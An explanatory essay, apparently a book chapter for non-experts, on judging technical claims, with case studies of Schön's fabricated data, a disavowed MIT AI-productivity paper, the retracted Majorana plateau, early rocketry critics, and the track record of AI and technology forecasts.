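Writing an engineering argument in Lean could still help the accountant, because the author would have to state every assumption. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" marks a missing step, and Bastounis and colleagues count a formal proof as complete only if it contains none. In a formal version of *Nanosystems*, each of Richard Jones's "black boxes" would have to appear as either a "sorry" or an explicit assumption. The accountant could count them and take the list to a chemist.

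She couldn't tell from the list which assumptions are true. Von Neumann stated his rule about averages openly, and most physicists still didn't question it for thirty years. For assumptions about matter, even a chemist's opinion may not be enough, and someone may have to do the experiment, as the Ottawa team did with its carbon tool.

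## Fabricated and selected data behind well-written papers

An experiment can test assumptions that no proof can, but readers have to trust that the numbers came from the instruments and that the authors didn't leave out any that disagree. The medical journals that tested their reviewers put errors in the manuscript that a careful reader could find. If an author invents or omits a measurement, even a careful reader may find no sign of it in the text.

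### Schön's repeated noise

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, reported that he could make carbon-based materials act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (Goodstein, 2002) reports that he averaged a paper every eight days from 1998 to the summer of 2001, with 20 collaborators in all. Much of the work used a field-effect transistor, a device in which a voltage applied across a thin insulating layer draws electric charge to the surface of a crystal. Schön reported that his insulating layers withstood voltages that destroyed those made by other researchers.

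Other laboratories tried to repeat his results and mostly failed. Physics World reported that people took these failures as evidence of his team's good crystals and experimental skill. Goodstein explains that results in this field depend on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample, so failing to reproduce a result doesn't prove anything.

The excuse is reasonable at first, but it weakens with every failure. Suppose only one laboratory in ten could repeat a genuine result, and none could repeat a false one. Five independent failures would lower the probability that the result is genuine from 50% to 37%, and twenty would lower it to 11%.

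The evidence that exposed him came from his graphs. *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (Physics Today, 2002) describes how researchers inside Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn of Princeton University that two of the graphs looked alike. One had appeared in *Nature* and the other in *Science*, and they were for different materials. When she laid one curve over the other, the random wiggles at both ends matched. Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same wiggles at one end of a third graph, for yet another material.

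Two materials might well produce curves of the same general shape, but the small deviations from that shape, which physicists call noise, should differ with every measurement. If a curve has 30 wiggles, each equally likely to go up or down, the chance that a second curve matches all of them is about one in a billion.

Schön said he had mixed up two figures, and he published a correction. A mix-up could have explained one duplicate. However, *May 24, 2002* (2012), a blog post by a member of the committee that investigated him, explains that some of the matching graphs had axes that differed in sign or by a whole-number factor, which sending a journal the wrong file wouldn't cause.

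### What the committee found

Bell Labs appointed five investigators in May 2002. In September, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) concluded in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases they examined. They found six others troubling but unproven, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired him immediately.

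The investigators couldn't check Schön's results directly. He had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and no working devices remained. But they found some of the numbers behind his graphs embedded in electronic drafts of his papers. In one example from Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), he had plotted the resistance of a plastic at two electric charges. When the investigators divided one set of numbers by 3.96, they got the other set, except for a single point.

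Elsewhere he had replaced measurements with a mathematical formula. He told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." In another paper his results were so precise that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to obtain them. A reader who treated untidy data as a sign of error would have trusted both papers more because of the fabrication.

The committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct. Others had supplied the starting materials, but Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and no co-author had witnessed any of the most important results. The measurements therefore rested on his word, although a list of well-known co-authors would have looked to the accountant like several independent checks.

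Beasley and colleagues rejected the idea that every author is responsible for an entire joint paper. They thought responsibility should depend on a person's expertise, seniority and part in the work, but found no widely accepted standard to apply. Physics Today reports that they left open whether Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, should have insisted on exceptional checks for such extraordinary results. Batlogg accepted that he hadn't asked for enough checks, but said research requires trust in colleagues.

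Physicists also disagreed about what the journals' referees should have done. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, because a paper becomes nearly impossible to evaluate once you allow for fraud. In Times Higher Education's *Top journals tarnished in fallout from alleged physics fraud*, the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Robert Laughlin blamed *Nature* and *Science* for being too eager to publish Schön's work. An editor at *Nature* replied that all of Schön's papers there had gone through rigorous review.

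Levy is right about the duplicated graphs, since a referee with one manuscript couldn't compare it with a paper at another journal. But a specialist could have noticed some of the other faults. One of the committee's three types of allegation was that results contradicted known physics. For instance, one material became superconducting too abruptly.

#### Doubts that stayed private

Some experts were worried long before the public heard about the problems. *May 28, 2002* (2012), another post by the committee member, says internal records showed that Bell Labs managers were seriously concerned from at least the summer of 2001. They urged Schön to help others reproduce his insulating films before announcing new breakthroughs. That autumn, some of the same managers publicly praised his latest transistor. The committee member thinks they had persuaded themselves that the problems were honest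 mistakes.

Brinkman writes in the American Physical Society's newspaper that most physicists who knew the subject were wary of the results, but thought the authors were mistaken rather than dishonest. A novice who read only papers and press releases would have missed this wariness. She could have learned more by asking a physicist in the field whether he believed the results and whether anyone he knew had repeated them.

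### Toner-Rodgers's unnamed company

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about what happened when an American company with more than 1,000 researchers gave some of them an AI tool for designing materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, the paper reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations than teams without it. It also reported that the researchers became less satisfied with their work.

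Two of the best-known economists studying technology and work praised the paper: David Autor, who told the Wall Street Journal he was "floored" (*MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*), and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize. The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic were among those that covered the findings, according to Futurism. The paper had not yet passed peer review.

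Then a computer scientist from outside MIT raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor took their own doubts to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record*, in which the two economists said they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Provenance means where the data came from and who has handled them since. MIT wanted the paper withdrawn, and its author had left the university.

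MIT said student privacy law prevented it from disclosing the review's findings. Outsiders therefore know that MIT doesn't trust the data, but MIT has not said publicly that he invented them.

Acemoglu and Autor could judge whether the economic reasoning was sound, assuming the data were real. They had no independent source for the data, so their praise gave a novice very little evidence that they were real, and praise from more economists looking at the same figures wouldn't have helped.

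#### What an outsider could have asked

Firms often let economists study them on condition of anonymity, so the unnamed company was not suspicious in itself. But an outsider could have asked whether anyone besides the author knew which company it was and had spoken to someone there. A second-year student had apparently obtained confidential records on the output, patents and job satisfaction of a very large research staff. That is possible, but a company would normally want a written agreement, and somebody at MIT could have checked whether one existed.

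A materials scientist could also have checked the number of patents. Few American companies employ more than 1,000 people to develop materials, so the list of candidates would have been short. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, and the scientist could then have looked for a company on the list whose filings had jumped.

The results were also very tidy. The gains shrank from 44% for new materials to 17% for new products, as one might expect, because many discoveries never reach the market. A genuine study could find that too, so the pattern alone was weak evidence of a problem. A better question was how the company had counted "new materials" consistently across such varied work. Somebody who had handled the records could have answered it in detail.

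MIT began its review less than three months after the paper appeared, but the public didn't learn of the problem until May. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March Congressional Research Service report on how generative AI is changing work among its documents on the case. For more than three months, a reader reassured by the lack of public criticism would have been misled.

### The Majorana plateau

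In the next case the measurements were real, but the authors chose which ones to show. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are easily disturbed. Microsoft hoped to build sturdier qubits from Majorana states, in which an electron is in effect shared between the two ends of a very thin wire. The company supported Leo Kouwenhoven's group in Delft, which published a paper in *Nature* in 2018 reporting strong evidence for these states.

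In theory, if the wire has a Majorana state, its conductance (how easily current flows) at zero voltage will be exactly 2e²/h, where e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant. If we call that value 1, the conductance should stay at 1 when experimenters slightly change the magnetic field or either of two control voltages, the "tunnel gate" and the "super gate". A graph of the conductance should therefore have a plateau at 1.

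TU Delft later asked four outside physicists to examine the full data. Their report, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues' *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance”*, compares the published graphs with what the authors had left out:

| What the published graph seemed to show | What readers didn't see |
|---|---|
| Conductance stays near 1 as the magnetic field changes | Four similar sweeps in which it rises to a single peak and falls again |
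| A wide plateau at 1 as the tunnel gate changes | A removed piece of data, and equally steady readings at about 1.25 |
| Conductance is almost exactly 1 at many settings | The points that weren't close to 1 |
| Conductance rises to 1 and stops as the super gate changes | The rest of the sweep, where it climbs as high as 1.7 |

In the first two graphs, stray electric charges near the wire had suddenly moved and reset the device, which made the flat part look wider than it was.

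The team's search method was likely to produce a plateau at 1 whether or not Majorana states were present. They chose a magnetic field at which conductance peaked, adjusted the voltages until the peak was about 1, and then looked closely at that spot. Any smooth peak looks flat close to its top. A parabola, for example, stays within 2% of its full height across the middle 14% of its base.

The authors then found that, because of a calibration mistake, their true conductance values were about 8% higher than they had reported. Their best plateau was therefore at nearly 1.1, which has no meaning in the theory. The value 1 had not been special, since they had found a plateau there only because they were looking for one at 1 and their meter read too low.

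Brouwer and colleagues found no fabrication and no evidence that the authors meant to mislead, but thought the team had fooled itself in its excitement. The authors told them they had naturally shown their best data and that *Nature* gave them no room for the subtleties. Kouwenhoven still saw signs of a plateau in some of the unpublished measurements.

#### Why selection matters so much

Suppose a wire with Majorana states shows a convincing plateau in every sweep, and a wire without them has a 3% chance of showing one in any given sweep. If the team chose a single sweep in advance and it showed a plateau, the likelihood ratio would be 33, and the probability that the wire has Majorana states would rise from 10% to 79%. If they made 100 independent sweeps and published the best, even a wire without Majorana states would produce a plateau 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 1.05,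 and the probability would stay at about 10%.

The published graph could be identical in both cases. To judge the graph as evidence, a reader needs to know how many sweeps the team made and how they chose this one. The team gave part of this information in the 2018 paper, reporting that they had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 extensively and found the hoped-for behaviour in two.

#### How it came out

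The physicist Sergey Frolov found in 2019 that he couldn't replicate the result, according to Gizmodo's *How Microsoft's Quantum Boast Went Bust*. He and Vincent Mourik, both former members of the Delft group, asked for the data and found that it didn't match the published graphs. In *Retraction Note* (March 2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues withdrew the paper, released the raw data and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour".

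Brouwer and colleagues thought that a critical and dedicated reader could have seen several of the problems in the published graphs, and that some readers had. But seeing them took knowledge of how such devices go wrong, and without it the accountant would have seen a flat line where the theory predicted one.

Kouwenhoven was also one of five physicists who reported Schön's duplicated graphs in 2002, so he knew well how data could mislead. He evidently still selected his own results too favourably. According to *Timeline retracted Majorana papers*, published by QuTech, the institute where he works, the university found him and the first author partly negligent and partly culpably negligent, but found no violation of scientific integrity.

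A second *Nature* paper from the same line of research was retracted with less outside help. According to the notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Authors retract second Majorana paper from Nature* (2022), the authors were preparing their data for public release when they discovered that someone had inappropriately deleted or cropped some of it. A rule that scientists must publish their raw data, such as the one QuTech adopted in 2022, can therefore expose faults before any outsider sees the data.

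### Microsoft's later chips

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said used topological qubits, an error-resistant kind it hoped to make from Majorana states. The company published a paper in *Nature* at the same time, but the journal's editors noted in the accompanying review file that the results were not evidence that the devices contained Majorana states. A novice who compared the announcement with that note would have seen the discrepancy without understanding the physics.

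Microsoft uses a program called the Topological Gap Protocol to decide whether a device is in the right state. In principle this is a good remedy for what went wrong in Delft, because a team that sets its test in advance can't choose whichever plateau it likes. The remedy depends on the program working as its authors describe.

Открытые системы's *Ученые высказали новые сомнения в квантовом прорыве Microsoft* (2026) reports that in June 2026 *Nature* published the physicist Henry Legg's criticism of the protocol used to test Microsoft's quantum devices. According to *Le physicien Henry Legg conteste la «percée quantique» revendiquée par Microsoft*, he alleges elementary coding errors and a lack of openness about the data. If he is right about the code, a device could pass the test without having the property the test is for. Passing would then be poor evidence that Microsoft's devices have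 that property, though they might still have it.

Microsoft rejected Legg's criticism when he first circulated it in 2025 and has not changed its position. Three weeks before *Nature* published his article, the company announced a new chip, Majorana 2. *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the chip keeps its quantum state for 20 seconds on average, compared with milliseconds for conventional quantum chips. Microsoft hopes to have a useful quantum computer by 2029.

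Other physicists doubted the new chip too. Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, described the announcement as part of a trend of bold claims with scant evidence. Posch (2026), in *Microsoft’s Topological Quantum Computing Claims Once Again In Question*, pointed out that much of the evidence in quantum computing is indirect. For example, 20 seconds would be impressive for a qubit, but an ordinary memory chip keeps its information for years. The figure therefore matters only if other measurements show that the device is a qubit of the claimed kind.

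At the end of June 2026, Microsoft and its critics still disagreed about whether the chips contained topological qubits. A novice has no good reason to side with Microsoft because of its announcements. The Delft retraction should make her only a little more cautious, because different people made the later devices and tested them differently.

### What exposed each case

| Case | First sign of trouble | Decisive evidence | Could a reader have seen it in one paper? |
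|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Other laboratories couldn't repeat the results | Identical noise in different graphs, then numbers left in old drafts | A specialist could have seen some of it |
| Toner-Rodgers | An outsider's concerns | MIT's confidential review | Probably not, though a reader could have asked about the company |
| Majorana paper of 2018 | Frolov couldn't repeat the result | The full set of measurements | A specialist could have seen some of it |

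Failed replication came first in both physics cases, but it didn't show what was wrong. Schön's defenders, and anyone defending the Delft group, could always blame the difficulty of the technique. Frolov found out more because he also obtained the data. Nobody could replicate Toner-Rodgers's study without knowing the company, so judging it depended entirely on where his records came from.

In all three cases, the paper's fluency and consistency were no evidence against the fault. An author who invents data can make them agree with the theory, each other and the text, and one who selects real data tends to remove whatever doesn't fit. Honest measurements are often messier. Suppose that one striking paper in a hundred contains invented data, that all of those papers look tidy, and that half of the honest ones do. A tidy paper then has about a 2% chance of containing invented data, up from 1%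 before its tidiness was considered.

The possibility of fabrication is no basis for accusing anyone. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief for the American Physical Society, told Physics Today that its *Physical Review* journals received only 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year, hardly any of them about invented data, though he said he didn't know how much went uncaught. Selecting data is probably much more common than fabricating it, because scientists can do it without meaning to deceive anyone.

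### Cheap questions for a novice

A novice can't inspect a laboratory, but she can find out a good deal from the paper, a web search and a few emails:

- Has a group with no connection to the authors repeated the result? If some tried and failed, how many were there?
- Who besides the main author saw the experiment or can confirm where the records came from?
- Can outsiders download the raw data, including measurements that the authors didn't use?
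- How many devices, samples or settings did the authors try, and did they decide in advance which to report?
- Does the paper claim as much as the press release does?

She can also ask someone in the field, in private, whether specialists believe it.

An honest author may give a poor answer to some of these. Jake Yeston, an editor at *Science*, told Scientific American that another disputed paper in this field had originally lacked important information about the authors' protocol. The journal corrected the paper instead of retracting it because specialists didn't agree that it was clearly wrong. Frolov still wanted a retraction. Missing details are a reason to ask for more, and the authors' response is better evidence of their honesty than the omission is of their dishonesty.

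Independent replication is the strongest evidence. Suppose other laboratories replicate 60% of genuine results within a few years but appear to replicate only 3% of false ones. A successful replication then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a prior of 10% to 69%, whereas the accountant's reading over the winter raised it only to 11%.

She could put the same questions to the Ottawa company that builds with single molecules, and ask a chemist to request its unpublished data.

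## Spaceflight and AI progress: doubted technical claims that came true

Kelvin, Kempe and Schön all satisfied careful readers, and all were wrong. But careful readers have also accepted arguments that prominent people dismissed and that turned out to be right, most famously about spaceflight. A novice who knew only the failures might decide that finding no mistake in an argument is no evidence that it is right.

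### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out what it takes to reach space in his 1903 study of rockets. A rocket throws gas backwards, and gains as much momentum (mass times velocity) in one direction as the gas carries away in the other. It gets lighter as it burns propellant, so each further kilogram of gas speeds it up more. Adding up these gains gives the rocket equation:

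Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. Rearranging the equation gives the ratio of loaded to empty mass that a rocket needs:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s in modern engines. The rocket must then weigh about 8.5 times as much with propellant as without it, so the structure, engines and cargo can make up 12% of the loaded rocket. With exhaust at 2 km/s, the ratio is about 110, and they can make up less than 1%. If the rocket drops empty tanks on the way, using two stages that each supply half the speed, each stage needs a ratio of only 2.9 with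 the faster exhaust, or 10.5 with the slower.

The American physicist Robert Goddard (1919) pointed out that making a rocket's exhaust five times faster reduces the necessary ratio of starting mass to final mass to its fifth root. A rocket that would have had to start at 100,000 times its final mass could start at ten times.

### What the critics got wrong

In January 1920 a New York Times editorial mocked Goddard's suggestion that a rocket could reach the Moon. It argued that a rocket wouldn't work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught in high schools. But a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the surrounding air only hinders it. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was flying to the Moon.

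Goddard had already tested the point, and reported in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921) that the thrust was even greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. He also answered a Mr Morrell, who had written in a London magazine that air friction would keep the rocket red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. Like Smalley, Morrell was criticising a design that nobody had proposed. He assumed the rocket would travel at high speed through dense air, but Goddard's rocket would stay below 2,000 feet a second for the first 20 miles, and at that height the air pressure is only 1% of its value at sea level.

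The New Zealand astronomer A. W. Bickerton made a more impressive objection in 1926, which the science writer David Darling quotes. To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second. At that speed each gram of the projectile has 15,180 calories of energy, but a gram of nitroglycerin releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that nitroglycerin couldn't escape even with nothing to carry.

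The accountant could have confirmed the 15,180 calories with a school formula. Bickerton wrongly assumed that the explosive has to escape. A rocket leaves nearly all its propellant behind, and much of the energy goes to the small part that continues. If all of nitroglycerin's energy went into the exhaust, the exhaust would move at about 3.5 km/s. If we also ignore gravity and air resistance during the climb, the rocket equation gives a starting mass about 24 times the mass that escapes. So each gram that escapes needs 23 grams of explosive, which release up to 34,500 calories, more than twice the 15,180 required. Hydrogen and oxygen release only about a quarter of 15,180 calories per gram, so they also fail Bickerton's test, but they powered the upper stages that sent astronauts to the Moon.

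A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have found no fault with Bickerton. She might also have thought Goddard was the crank, because he wrote that he was keeping further principles confidential and that they would lead to results "sufficiently sensational to satisfy anyone".

### Why a clean check was worth more here

The case for spaceflight has few premises, chiefly a one-line equation and conservation of momentum, which physicists had relied on for more than two centuries. A reader with school physics could follow all of it and had a fair chance of noticing that Bickerton's argument against it wrongly assumed the fuel had to escape Earth's gravity too.

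In the formula for the check, v and d were both high. If 90% of false arguments of this kind have a visible fault and the reader notices 70% of those faults, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. That raises a prior of 50% to 73%, compared with 53% for the accountant's winter of reading.

The main unknown was whether engineers could build light enough tanks and an engine with fast enough exhaust. The rocket equation gives the requirements for both, and people had been building rockets for centuries, so Goddard could measure how far he still had to go. Drexler's exploratory engineering also starts from known physics, but his factory has many missing parts, and no single measurement shows how close anyone is to building it.

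A reader who checked the equation would have learned almost nothing about when people would fly to the Moon. Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose 41 feet in March 1926, and the Moon landing came 43 years later, after governments had spent enormous sums on missiles and spacecraft. Someone who believed in 1921 that the trip was possible was right, but spaceflight would have been a poor investment for her savings.

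### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Spaceflight is one case, and people tell its story because it succeeded. Forecasts of AI progress are better evidence about whom to believe, because researchers recorded many of them before anyone knew the outcomes.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four concerned what AI systems would achieve on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

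| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the specialists were less surprised. The four results aren't independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. A single result favours the specialists' view over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1, and the combined ratio is much closer to that than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

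The same tournament gives a good reason not to trust specialists' optimism in general. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

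Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters did almost equally well. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so a novice could have matched most of them by using that rule.

### Forecasts since 2024

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

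In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes become outdated while they were still being collected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the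 survey was still open, the research group METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled one of the seven in September 2026, and its Lean version shows the theorem to be correct. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

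AI experts haven't always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 of them and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The only outcome outside their 90% confidence intervals was that AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

Some forecasters were also close on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic on a test of fixing software faults, predicting 88% when the best model scored 80.9%. They were worse at predicting how the world would respond, expecting half the revenue that leading AI companies earned and about three times as much public concern about technology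 as there was.

### Should a novice have believed the company leaders?

AI company leaders raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and Goldman would tell a novice to consider that financial interest. But the leaders also see models that nobody outside their companies can use. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares groups of forecasters, lists this early look at the next generation of AI as the leaders' main strength.

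Todd's review suggests that in this period the leaders' inside information improved their forecasts more than their bias distorted them. He found that when they said something would happen within six months, a listener would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen. Listeners can correct for a bias if they know roughly how large it is. Someone who ignored the leaders because of their interests would have relied on forecasts of slower progress, which were less accurate.

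But Todd worked out this correction after seeing the results, so it may not fit the next 18 months. Progress was also unusually fast, which makes people who always say that something will happen soon look wise. They look foolish when progress is slow, as the specialists in carbon capture did.

Insiders also made some bad predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and counted only one as correct, the gold medal in mathematics. The misses were:

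- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a verdict of "missed" doesn't distinguish a forecast that came true a few months late from one that never will. *2025 in AI predictions* says Amodei was probably wrong about code, but that it wouldn't be surprising if the true share was quite high.

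*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, shows that a forecast can be far off and still be useful. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, progress they expected to take a year took about eighteen months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

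Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but his mistaken forecast also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals would use the technology. That is a different kind of mistake from getting a date wrong by six months. A novice has better reason to defer to AI insiders about what the next model will be able to do than about what will happen to another profession.

### How often technology forecasts come true

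To estimate a base rate, we need longer lists covering more kinds of technology. The most useful one comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to judge the list.

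Raters judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

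Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Similarly, the economist John Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who had projected the progress of 1966 forward would have overestimated advances in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated them only in electronics.

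*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked a different collection of predictions, all made at least ten years ahead, and counted one as a success if the event happened close to the predicted date. For a twenty-year forecast, that meant within six years either way. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed.

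| Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, all fields (Albright) | About 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, computers and communication (Albright) | About 80% |
| Technology forecasts at least ten years ahead (Mullins) | 37% (47 of 128) |
| American predictions of 1890–1940 (Wise) | Less than half |

These studies disagree about how much expertise helps. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. In Mullins's sample, 16% of the forecasts made by asking experts succeeded, compared with 48% of those made by extending numerical trends. But all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, which may have asked harder questions. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something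 would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

A reasonable starting point is therefore 35–50% for a dated forecast that a serious forecaster considers likely, and perhaps 80% if it concerns computing. The accountant should start much lower for a machine like Drexler's factory, because the lists contain many modest improvements, and a factory that builds with single atoms is more like human hibernation than business computers. The 10% prior in the earlier examples is a defensible guess for such a machine by a given date, but nobody has counted enough radical proposals to check it.

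A claim that something is possible deserves a higher prior if it doesn't say when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on impressions rather than a count, suggests that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often expected it too soon. Tsiolkovsky and Goddard fit this pattern, but they are also the kind of people that readers of old predictions remember.

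The choice of base rate can matter more than the check. If the accountant starts from 80% instead of 45% because a forecast concerns computing, the odds are nearly five times higher, about the same increase as a specialist's careful reading produced in the earlier example. Her own reading would raise 45% only to 48%. But the 80% comes from a few forecasts in one book, written just as computer chips began decades of steady improvement, so she shouldn't assume it applies to every claim about software.

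### Which cases people remember

Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Proponents list predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list embarrassing failures. Both lists can be accurate without showing how often forecasts succeed.

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 technical claims and 50 of them come true. People keep talking about 25 of the successes, because a vindicated outsider makes a good story, but only about ten of the 950 failures. A reader who hears these stories may conclude that dismissed claims usually come true, even though 95% of them failed.

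The opposite happens with claims that experts endorse. If 900 of 1,000 such claims are right, and people retell 1% of the correct ones but half of the mistakes, a reader hears of nine successes and 50 mistakes. Kelvin's age of the Earth and Schön's transistors are famous because respected physicists were wrong. These cases show how a careful reader can miss a false claim, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

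Scored lists are better, but they have gaps too. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, and the rest may have been more or less accurate. Forecasters also choose what to predict, so a list omits what they failed to imagine. The resolved questions in the 2022 tournament cover only a few years, and Todd's review covers a period when AI progressed unusually fast.

The accountant can still use the famous cases to learn what to look for, such as premises like Bickerton's that the fuel must escape. To estimate a base rate, she needs a list of claims that someone compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with the unremarkable failures left in.
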